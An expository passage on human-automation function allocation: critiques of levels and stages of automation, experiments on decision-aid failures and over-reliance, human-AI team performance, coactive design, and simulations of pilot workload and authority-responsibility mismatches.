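Several airlines tried using levels of automation and gave up on them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report by an FAA working group on how airlines manage automated flight. The airlines' policies originally set out a strict hierarchy of levels. After using it for a while, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on parts of the system separately and in different combinations. They rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination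 suited the situation. According to MITRE, other aircraft operators recognise only three levels. Fewer levels are easier to remember, but someone still has to rank the combinations.

Drilling engineers had a similar experience. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger said that a technical group on drilling automation had discussed the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson, surprised, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the concept was an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This anecdote comes from one workshop, so the airlines' experience is better evidence.

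A separate scale for each stage solves part of the airlines' problem. A flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, and an autopilot does the steering. When only the flight director is on, the machine does much of the deciding and the pilot does the acting, so describing the arrangement takes two scales. But an autothrottle and an autopilot both act, one controlling engine power and the other the aircraft's path. A pilot may use either without the other, so the airline would need a scale for each function as well as each stage.

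NASA's tool works at that level of detail, but using it takes a lot of work. If every one of the 137 functions needs a 35-question form, one assessor has to give nearly 4,800 answers, and Proud and colleagues admit that filling in the forms can be tiresome. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that if each combination of function, stage and circumstances needs its own level, the scheme risks only describing individual cases, without making general predictions that would help a designer choose. Wickens (2017) responds to similar concerns in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that a model based on the degree of automation, which combines level and stage in one ranking, can address some of them. That depends on how well the ranking predicts performance in experiments.

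Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions. He argues that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and the car industry's levels of automated driving wrongly assume that more automation must mean less human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. Playing the piano involves little automation, and the player has a lot of control. A surgical robot can have high levels of both, since it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Shneiderman recommends aiming for high automation and high human control in complex tasks that designers don't fully understand.

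He also thinks that both automation and human control can go too far. The Boeing 737 MAX manual did not describe the automated system involved in two crashes, and pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from using reverse thrust until sensors show that the plane is on the ground.

Separate scales for each stage can describe a surgical robot. The surgeon decides where to cut, with little or no automation of that decision, and the machine helps carry out the movement. Shneiderman accepts that the four stages refine the discussion, but he says they still imply that full automation is the goal. This criticism seems unfair to the people who used the stages. Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure can lead to a lower level of automation as easily as a higher one, and Proud and colleagues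 found that complete autonomy was often impractical. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that others had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Shneiderman's objection is stronger within a single stage. On NASA's decide scale, a computer that ranks all the options and shows everything, including its reasons, is at level 5. To reach level 6, it has to show fewer options, and by level 8 it shows none. The scale therefore counts hiding information as more automation, although a designer can choose separately how much the computer does and how much it reveals. In their mixed design, the TNO researchers had to combine "Level 6 behavior" with "Level 4 transparency" to describe the single stage in which the system interprets what it detects.

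## What experiments show about automating different stages

In answering the critics of levels of automation, Wickens relies on ranking systems by their degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it works at a higher level, at a later stage, or both.

On the sepsis ward, software that gives one diagnosis has a higher degree of automation than software that lists five possibilities. The degree is higher still if the software also recommends a drug, and higher again if a pump then delivers the drug automatically. Systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too, as the system with the pump does.

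We cannot use the rules to rank a higher level of automation at an earlier stage against a lower level at a later stage. Suppose software at one hospital diagnoses sepsis with no human input and physicians handle treatment, while at another hospital physicians diagnose sepsis and software lists suitable drugs. The diagnostic software works at a higher level, but the drug list supports a later stage. To say which hospital has automated more, we would need a scale for weighing a higher level against a later stage, and nobody has one.

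Ranking whole workplaces by how automated they are is harder still. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed an experiment in which specialists had rated how automated six scenarios in a nuclear plant simulator were. They tried to confirm the ratings by measuring how many automatic devices were involved, how long these were active and how often operators had to stand in for them. Depending on the formula, a scenario could rank almost anywhere, and no formula reproduced the specialists' ratings. Most experiments avoid this problem by changing one aid and keeping the rest the same.

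### The average trade-off

The main prediction about degree of automation is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve people's performance and reduce their workload while it works, but make them perform worse when it fails, partly because they have lost situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis, which tested this prediction by combining the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, but none included a pair that the rules cannot rank.

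Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice. The first ranking ran from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom. The second was by result, such as how quickly people found a fault, and it counted two conditions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if more automation always went with a higher result, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and about 0 if there was no consistent pattern. The researchers then averaged tau across the experiments.

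| Result | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The negative figure for workload is a benefit, and the other two negative figures are costs. Routine performance improved most consistently, with 12 of the 16 experiments finding an improvement and only one finding the opposite. The costs were less consistent. Five of nine experiments found worse return-to-manual performance with more automation. Five of 11 found a loss of situation awareness, four found no difference and two found a gain. The situation awareness figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers counted following an aid's wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness.

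These averages don't measure the size of the effects. In an experiment with only two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a slight but statistically significant loss counts as much as a large one. The researchers also tested only for effects in the direction they expected. A two-sided test, which allows for the opposite result, would double the p-values to about 6% for return-to-manual performance and 10% for situation awareness. Only the improvement in routine performance would then meet the usual 5% threshold.

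### Where the cost begins

Six of the 18 experiments compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. For this group, the meta-analysis reports an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance. (The individual results it lists give about +0.74 for routine performance, which does not affect the argument.) The researchers concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once automation takes over part of choosing an action, because choosing for themselves helps them keep track of the situation. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

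The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory, which used the same simulation and engineering students each time. The average correlation across the other seven experiments that measured return-to-manual performance is about −0.17.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which 56 students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When a fault set off an alarm, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student had to control the affected part of the system by hand.

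The students worked in four groups of 14. The first group had no aid, and the second had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. After a training session, the students completed five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups used their aids in the middle three.

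When the aids worked, their users diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% in the unaided group. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with 28 seconds for students with either of the other aids, and reported the largest drop in workload.

In the last block, when the students worked without their aids, none of the groups had become worse at diagnosis. They found faults faster than in the first block, probably because of practice. Only students whose aid had carried out the actions for them got worse at keeping the oxygen within limits. They did this slightly worse than in the first block, while students whose aid had left the actions to them did it considerably better. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect as weak.

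In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a correlation of about −0.82. The most automated of the three aids did worse than each of the other two, which tied with each other. Two of the three pairs therefore count as negative, and tau, corrected for the tie, is −2/√(3 × 2). As a result, a slight loss on one of three measures appears as a strong correlation.

The result also suggests a different boundary, between selecting actions and carrying them out. Students who received a list of recommended actions showed no loss when the list disappeared, even though it had helped them select actions. Only students who had stopped carrying out the actions showed a loss, which fits Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade.

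The other experiment tested 32 students during the day and again between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the one that also carried out repairs. The more automated aid, while it was working, let tired students find faults as quickly as they did during the day. But when those students returned to manual work, they had much more difficulty at night than during the day, while users of the diagnostic aid did not. The experiment had no aid that recommended actions without performing them, so it can't show whether the difficulty came from handing over the choice of action or its execution.

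Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that found the opposite. It compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After the aid failed completely, people who had used the veto version did better at manual work, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The veto version gave them a fixed time to check, and the groups worked under different time pressure, so the difference may not be due only to the degree of automation. Still, the result suggests that a higher degree of automation need not make people less attentive if they have time and a reason to check.

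A designer can reasonably conclude from these experiments that people need practice at any task they may have to take over, but the experiments don't establish that the danger begins with action selection.

### When the aid gives wrong advice

An aid can also fail by giving wrong advice while appearing to work normally. Manzey and colleagues tested this with one false diagnosis at the end of the fourth block, although they had warned the students to check. Six of the 14 students with the diagnostic aid followed the false diagnosis, as did seven with the aid that listed actions and five with the aid that performed them. There is no sign that more automation made students more likely to accept the false diagnosis, but a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

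Of the 18 students who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. An investigator with only a log of their mouse clicks would have concluded that these 11 had checked the diagnosis properly.

Seeing an automated aid fail seems to help prevent over-reliance on it. In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, people who had seen the aid fail in practice relied on it less than people who had not. Manzey and colleagues found in their own second experiment that a failure affected behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did.

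The stage of automation mattered more in an experiment with pilots, which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) report in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended how to respond. The displays represented a smart icing system, which, as Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe it, uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring how ice changes its performance and control.

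The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Manzey and colleagues attribute this mainly to pilots following the display even when it contradicted what they physically felt in flight. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

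Rovira and colleagues, whose work Manzey and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in simulated military command decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific decision. These two experiments support a boundary between analysis and action selection better than the −0.90 figure does, but they concern a different kind of failure. They suggest that people find it harder to resist a wrong recommendation than a wrong description, not that they lose the skill to do the job.

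The students in Berlin did not show this pattern, perhaps because they could open the relevant readings one by one, whereas the pilots had to interpret an unfamiliar situation while landing. No experiment has tested that explanation directly. If it is correct, a recommended dose in a hospital would be riskier than a displayed diagnosis mainly where staff have little time or no independent way to check.

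### Leaving the last step to a person

Armed forces often propose to automate the search for a target and leave the decision to fire to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested this arrangement with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to keep to a flight path, respond to warning lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground. Each target was a cube, sphere or pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

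In some trials, the pilots did everything themselves. In partly automated trials, the computer found and identified the targets, but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. In fully automated trials, the computer also fired. The pilots flew the aircraft and watched the gauges in every trial, so Hancock could measure whether automating targeting left them more attention for those tasks.

Participants kept to the flight path most accurately with full automation and least accurately with none. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept control of the weapon, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 with full automation. Hancock concludes that the results support leaving the final release to pilots. A difference of about half a second is weak support for that conclusion, particularly since participants flew more accurately with full automation. He acknowledges that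 it is difficult to say how much flying accuracy a faster response is worth.

The experiment also can't show which arrangement hits the right targets more often. Pilots made almost no targeting errors in the trials where they fired, and in the fully automated trial they only had to report afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Each automated trial had one computer error, and targets appeared about once a minute for six minutes. A pilot on a long patrol, who might see one target in several hours, would find it much harder to stay alert.

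Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding, because pilots would be responsible for a weapon they could not control. Their ratings of stress, time pressure and mental effort showed no such difference. This may be because the trials were short and the targets were only shapes. The ratings are weak evidence of how a pilot would feel about having responsibility without authority in combat, and they can't be used to judge whether it would be fair to blame her.

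### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about experts doing complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments used non-students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance improved with automation in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, stayed the same in two of the others and worsened in the fourth. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect. The meta-analysis reports that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but with only one such experiment it could hardly have detected a difference.

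Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators. In the experiment reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with automation ranging from none to extensive. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

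Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the computer system itself kept working. The crews used it to test the plant's pressure relief equipment, and the failure was a valve that did not close. A good aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that wouldn't show how the crew would cope if the aid disappeared or gave them wrong instructions.

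They also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They think the test of situation awareness partly measured general knowledge of the plant. It asked operators how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators did report more difficulty staying in the loop with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

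Wickens and colleagues add that with eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in handling failures. This is a fair reason not to treat "no significant effect" as "no effect", but it does not explain the rise in situation awareness, which was statistically detectable. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their measure in a 2018 presentation, saying it had responded as expected to changes of scenario and had worked well in another experiment at the laboratory. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), they answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion.

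An earlier experiment with automated procedures, on a simulator of the French utility EDF, did measure routine performance and found that automation made it more efficient. It found no effect on handling failures, situation awareness or workload. This null result is also hard to interpret, because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In another study, where automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, specialists searched the records and flagged 17 probable cases of crews falling out of the loop. After further analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent.

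On balance, Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that nobody should assume a result from students will hold in a control room, but not that experts are unaffected, because the nuclear crews never had to manage without the aid they had been using. Wickens and colleagues are right about that flaw, and they accept that the question about experts remains open. The experiment is still of practical use to the operator of a nuclear plant, because a valve can fail while the computer is working perfectly, and in that situation more automated procedures did no detectable harm.

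Other work in complex settings gives some support to high levels of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people doing a control task reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants when automation was at its highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit and might cost less.

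The degree of automation also leaves out design choices that matter to professionals. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators performed several simulated flight tasks with automation that could take over when their workload became too high. The researchers varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why, and whether the aviators could choose when to hand over a task. The choice helped them understand the situation across handovers. The explanations increased their workload, and they understood the situation better without them. All four versions could have the same degree of automation, yet the aviators did best with voluntary handovers and no explanations.

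### When an early stage fails

A 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control gives a reason to doubt the lumberjack effect's implication that automating an early stage is the cautious choice. Its 192 participants had to prevent conflicts between aircraft, with one or both of two aids. The less automated aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while the more automated one resolved them itself. The automation failed once, and the experimenters recorded whether participants noticed and how quickly.

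| Aids available | What failed | Result compared with people who had only automatic resolution, which failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Automatic resolution only | Miss rate 8 percentage points lower, and detection 23.6 seconds faster |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | Miss rate 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | Miss rate 42 points higher |

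Working highlights helped people catch a failure of the more automated aid. But people who had only highlighting had the highest miss rate, even though their system was the least automated. The experimenters think these participants relied on the highlights to tell them where to look, so they had little reason to examine a conflict that wasn't highlighted.

This does not directly contradict the meta-analysis. Return-to-manual performance matters once people know the automation has failed, whereas this experiment tested whether they notice the failure. A physician who knows the dosing software is down can calculate the dose herself, perhaps slowly, but if the alert filter leaves out a patient, she may not know that the patient needs attention. Keeping the decision with a person is therefore not enough to make early-stage automation safe. The highlighting experiment also suggests that two aids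 protect against each other's failures only if they don't fail together. A diagnostic program and a dosing program that read the same faulty sensor would offer little such protection.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Pak and colleagues contrast the general public with the trained operators in experiments on the lumberjack effect. Those operators were mostly students with some hours of training, so they were more like ordinary users than the contrast implies. But they had a fixed task and a known set of possible faults, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about a lease, a rash and a tax return on the same afternoon.

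Researchers studying AI advice usually ask instead whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 such studies in 2024, covering tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two. Pairs tended to do better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance overall.

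A person can benefit from working with an AI system even when the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. In Goh and colleagues' study, for example, physicians with GPT-4 still scored slightly above those without it. A hospital that isn't allowed to let a model diagnose patients by itself would compare the pair with an unaided physician. If it could use the model alone, it would have to ask how much accuracy it lost by involving the physician and whether it had other reasons to keep her involved. That question will arise more often as AI systems outperform people at more tasks.

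Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 74 studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Only 10 studies included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data to compare studies with and without this feedback.

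The measure is Hedges' *g*, here the pair's score minus the score of the better member working alone, divided by the spread of the scores. A negative figure means that the better member would have done better alone.

| Conditions | Estimated *g* | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
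| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that people who got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the system working alone. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and without feedback people don't find out which explanations misled them. The evidence that feedback helps pairs outperform both the person and the system is much weaker, because both intervals for studies with feedback include zero. None of the 74 studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so pairs in the studies with feedback may have done better for another reason, such as easier tasks.

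If Berger and colleagues are right, how stages are divided between people and automated systems matters less than whether the person making the decisions learns how they turned out. A hospital could test this by giving half its radiologists the confirmed diagnosis after each case they read with AI support. The test would have to use old cases, because a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a new scan showed cancer, and may never hear about a patient who goes elsewhere.

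## Designing for coordination instead of division

A person and a machine can exchange feedback, among other things, whichever of them performs a given stage. Some researchers would make such exchanges the main subject of design. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that dividing a task and assigning the parts isn't enough for people and machines to work well together.

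In their objection, Johnson and colleagues draw on years of their own work on adjustable automation, in which a system decides while running which functions to automate and at what level. Engineers developed this approach because the best performer for a function can change with the situation. The group found it hard to know what to adjust and when, since changing one function's level of automation can affect the rest of the work in ways that are difficult to predict. A level describes how much the machine does, but not what the person needs to know about the machine's work or how she could help with it.

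The linguist Herbert Clark contrasted playing a solo with playing a duet. A musician might play the same notes in both, but in the duet she also has to listen to her partner and keep time with them. A list of who plays which notes leaves out this coordination.

Johnson and colleagues call a party dependent if it lacks something it needs to do a job alone, such as a skill, knowledge or time. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties make up for what they lack or help each other do better. Some of these relationships are necessary, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object by itself, and others are optional, such as a warning or a progress report. Each relationship can also create new needs. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

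### How coactive design works

Designers first break the task into subtasks and identify what each one requires, including knowledge, perception, decisions and physical abilities. They then list the possible teams for each subtask, with one party performing it and the others supporting. They colour each party's entry, and the colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
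| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Must help for the subtask to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The designers choose which of these relationships to support and work out what each one requires. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means each can influence the other through orders, suggestions or warnings. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each as the chosen relationships need, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

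Finally, the designers build something that meets the requirements, such as a display or an alert, and check how it affects the other relationships in the table. This check applies Dekker and Woods's argument that automating one piece of work changes the rest. After the check, the designers often have to return to an earlier step.

### One row for an uncrewed boat

Suppose a coastguard is designing an uncrewed patrol boat that has to tell fishing vessels from smugglers. An operator ashore can see what the boat's camera sees. One row of the table, with invented ratings, might look like this.

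| Subtask | Ability needed | Boat performs, operator supports | Operator performs, boat supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify a vessel | Interpret camera images | Boat yellow, operator yellow | Operator yellow, boat orange |

The boat's software is usually right but confuses smugglers with fishing boats that have stowed their nets. The operator knows the local fleet and could correct some of these errors, so her support is useful but optional. If she did the classifying herself, the boat's support would be essential, because she can see nothing without its camera. She would sometimes be wrong too, because she has other boats to watch.

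The coastguard decides that the boat will classify vessels and the operator will help. Johnson and colleagues work through a similar case from a 2001 thesis by Fong, whose remotely driven robot could ask a person "Are these rocks?" and send a picture. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. The boat's requirements follow in the same way:

- **Observability:** the operator must see the image, the vessel's recent track and how confident the software is. The boat's software must be able to tell whether she is available.
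- **Predictability:** she must be able to count on the boat to ask before it acts on a doubtful classification, and know what it will do if she doesn't reply.
- **Directability:** her answer must change both the classification and what the boat does next, and the boat must be able to get her attention.

In a four-stage table, this row would be an entry under information analysis, listing the machine as performer and perhaps a level of automation. The coastguard could fill in that entry without noticing that the operator needs the vessel's track.

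However, the row doesn't guarantee a good design. Suppose the software misclassifies 12 of 100 vessels and refers the 20 classifications with the lowest confidence to the operator. If eight of the errors are among those 20 and she corrects them all, four errors remain among the classifications she wasn't prompted to review. To catch them, she would need the time and the ability to open any classification unprompted, much as operators of the TNO interface could look at unfiltered data.

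### A robot and a fire hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose to a tap and drive a car. DARPA delayed communication with the robot by at least half a second.

The table helped the team decide where to spend nine months of preparation. The operator could do little to help the robot balance because of the delay, so the team put a lot of effort into the walking software. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't write software to do it. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the robot's hand reliably, so the team let both try.

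The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its own grip and the automation gave the operator no chance to check it. They then let her step through the recording, and later change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose trials, the team ran 50 of these recorded sequences, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

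The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% through clumsier joint-by-joint controls. The team would have failed three of the five hose trials without the joint-by-joint controls, which a designer might well have removed.

The team came first out of 26, scoring 52 of 60 possible points, while the runner-up scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, which fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that their system did well by recovering from mistakes. But the contest was not a controlled test of design methods, because the teams also had different programmers, operators and walking software, any of which could account for the result. Johnson and colleagues also accept that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without the table.

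### Simulating the work

Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to find coordination problems before anyone built the system. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) distinguish taskwork, which is needed to reach the goal no matter who does it, from teamwork, which arises because several parties share the job. They require each party to be able to perform all its assigned functions together, including teamwork, as well as each one separately. The researchers simulate the work because, according to the companion paper *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, many effects of an allocation appear only as events unfold.

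Their model consists of actions and the information or physical conditions that those actions read and change. A pilot who controls airspeed by hand performs one action, which reads and changes the airspeed. With an autopilot, the pilot sets a target speed, and the autopilot reads the target and changes the airspeed. The model must then include a second action and a new piece of information, the target, which exists only because two parties share the work.

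The simulation keeps a list of actions in the order they are due and passes each to the pilot or the automation, depending on the allocation. The simulated pilot can handle only a limited number of actions at once, and delays or interrupts the less important ones when there are too many.

Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the project's final report to NASA, describes a test of four allocations on a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. In the highly automated one, air traffic controllers send instructions straight to the flight computer, which plans and follows the route. In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and enters them into the computer. In the mixed one, the computer handles the route over the ground while the pilot sets targets for altitude and speed. In the mostly manual one, the pilot also sets the heading,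 and the autopilot holds all three targets.

The team simulated 360 flights. Some went to plan, while others had a late clearance to descend or an unexpected route change or tailwind. The team also varied how many actions the pilot could handle at once and how far ahead the pilot planned.

In *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), Pritchett, Kim and Feigh set out eight measures and point out that improving a design on one may make it worse on another. Five of the measures are workload, how coherent each party's set of functions is, mismatches between responsibility and authority, interruptions by the automation, and whether conditions exceed what the automation can handle. The other three are how predictable the pilot's work is, whether the allocation suits the pilot's way of working, and how well the flight goes. The table gives averages for some of these measures.

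| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no limit on workload | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions that belong entirely to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Interruptions of checklists and briefings per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds well off the planned descent after a late clearance | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

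The mixed allocation used an intermediate level of automation but gave the pilot the most work, because it combined the monitoring required by the automated allocations with much of the button-pushing required by the manual one. The pilot's actions added up to about 40 minutes in a descent that normally takes about 28, so the pilot often had to do several things at once.

The two more automated allocations required fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the actions tended to take longer. Most of the pilot's remaining work was monitoring.

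No allocation was best in every situation. Aircraft broke fewer air traffic restrictions with the more manual allocations after a late clearance, and with the more automated ones in a tailwind. The first result depends heavily on the team's assumption that pilots would not notice and override the flight computer's preset limit on how fast the aircraft would descend. A pilot who did notice might have done as well with the automated allocations. The simulation is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for choosing the best allocation.

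### Answering for a machine's work

The simulated pilots had so much to monitor partly because they were still accountable for functions that the automation performed. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, call this an authority-responsibility mismatch, a problem that David Woods identified in 1985. They use "authority" to mean the job of carrying out a task, which is narrower than the power to change or stop it, and "responsibility" to mean accountability for the outcome to an organisation, a regulator or the law. When one party does a task and another is accountable for it, the accountable party needs information about the work, has to monitor it and may have to intervene.

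In a highly automated cockpit, for example, the flight computer guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next, but the pilot remains responsible for the route, so she has to confirm which waypoint is active, check the distance to it and monitor progress. A stage diagram would show the computer handling guidance and nothing for the pilot to do.

The hidden work of supervising automation can be substantial. Suppose a nurse is responsible for eight automatic infusion pumps, and checking one properly takes a minute. If she has to check each pump every ten minutes, she spends 48 minutes of every hour on checks, even though a table of stages lists infusion as the machine's job.

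This monitoring is also easy to drop. In Eric Johnson's report, the simulated pilots shed the extra monitoring when they reached their workload limit or were responding only to immediate needs. The team had given monitoring a low priority, so the result reflects a plausible assumption about pilots. A pilot who stopped monitoring would still be answerable for functions that nobody was watching. *Models for responsibility assignment* describes a related weakness called unassigned responsibility, in which nobody is responsible for a critical task. A hospital could create this weakness by assigning an infusion to a pump without deciding who should watch it.

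The number of mismatches depends on who a designer thinks is accountable. The Georgia Tech team counted three mismatched functions in the highly automated cockpit, two in the mostly automated one, one in the mixed one and none in the mostly manual one. The team assumed that a certified autopilot is itself responsible for basic control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed. But a court can't hold an autopilot accountable, so if the pilot isn't accountable for these functions, the manufacturer or another party must be. If the pilot is accountable, the counts rise to six, five, four and three.

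Mismatches can also occur between people. Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with a crew in each and one air traffic controller. They combined five ways of dividing the tasks between air and ground with five ways of dividing responsibility for them. The total demands on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it carried out. This is partly because, in the simulation, each party instantly monitored every action that it was responsible for but someone else performed. Real people would check less often, and a check would sometimes take longer than the action.

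The crews and the controller had to exchange the most information when they divided the tasks about equally, because each needed to know what the other had done. Giving one party all the tasks avoided these exchanges, but left the other with a lot to monitor if it was still responsible.

When a machine performs a function for which a person is accountable, a designer can remove the mismatch by returning the function to that person or making someone else accountable. Otherwise, the person needs time to monitor the machine and the means to judge what she sees. For example, a display of the pump's flow rate does little to help a nurse who can't tell what the rate should be. Pritchett has described people who lack the time or knowledge to check a machine as "cognitively railroaded" into following it.

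*Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* offers a way to make such problems visible. As well as allocating functions, designers would mark where a person or machine can choose what to do and where they identify the consequences of their decisions. Adding the monitoring tasks to the same diagram would show whether the person at each point has any time left.

### The case for keeping stages

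Defenders of stages can reply that these methods also begin by dividing the work. Johnson and colleagues need a conventional task analysis to produce the rows of their table. The Georgia Tech team divided the descent into 21 functions on four levels, and their coherence percentages depend on how they drew that hierarchy. Hancock mentions a more holistic approach, in which designers do not split off any task for complete automation and the person keeps an overall picture of the operation, but those designers must still decide what the machine will help with.

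This reply shows that the approaches are compatible. A coastguard could use the four stages as a first set of rows and then ask who could support whom. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) likewise treats teamwork as part of allocation. But the reply doesn't answer the main objection that designers who stop after assigning the stages leave out the work of coordination.

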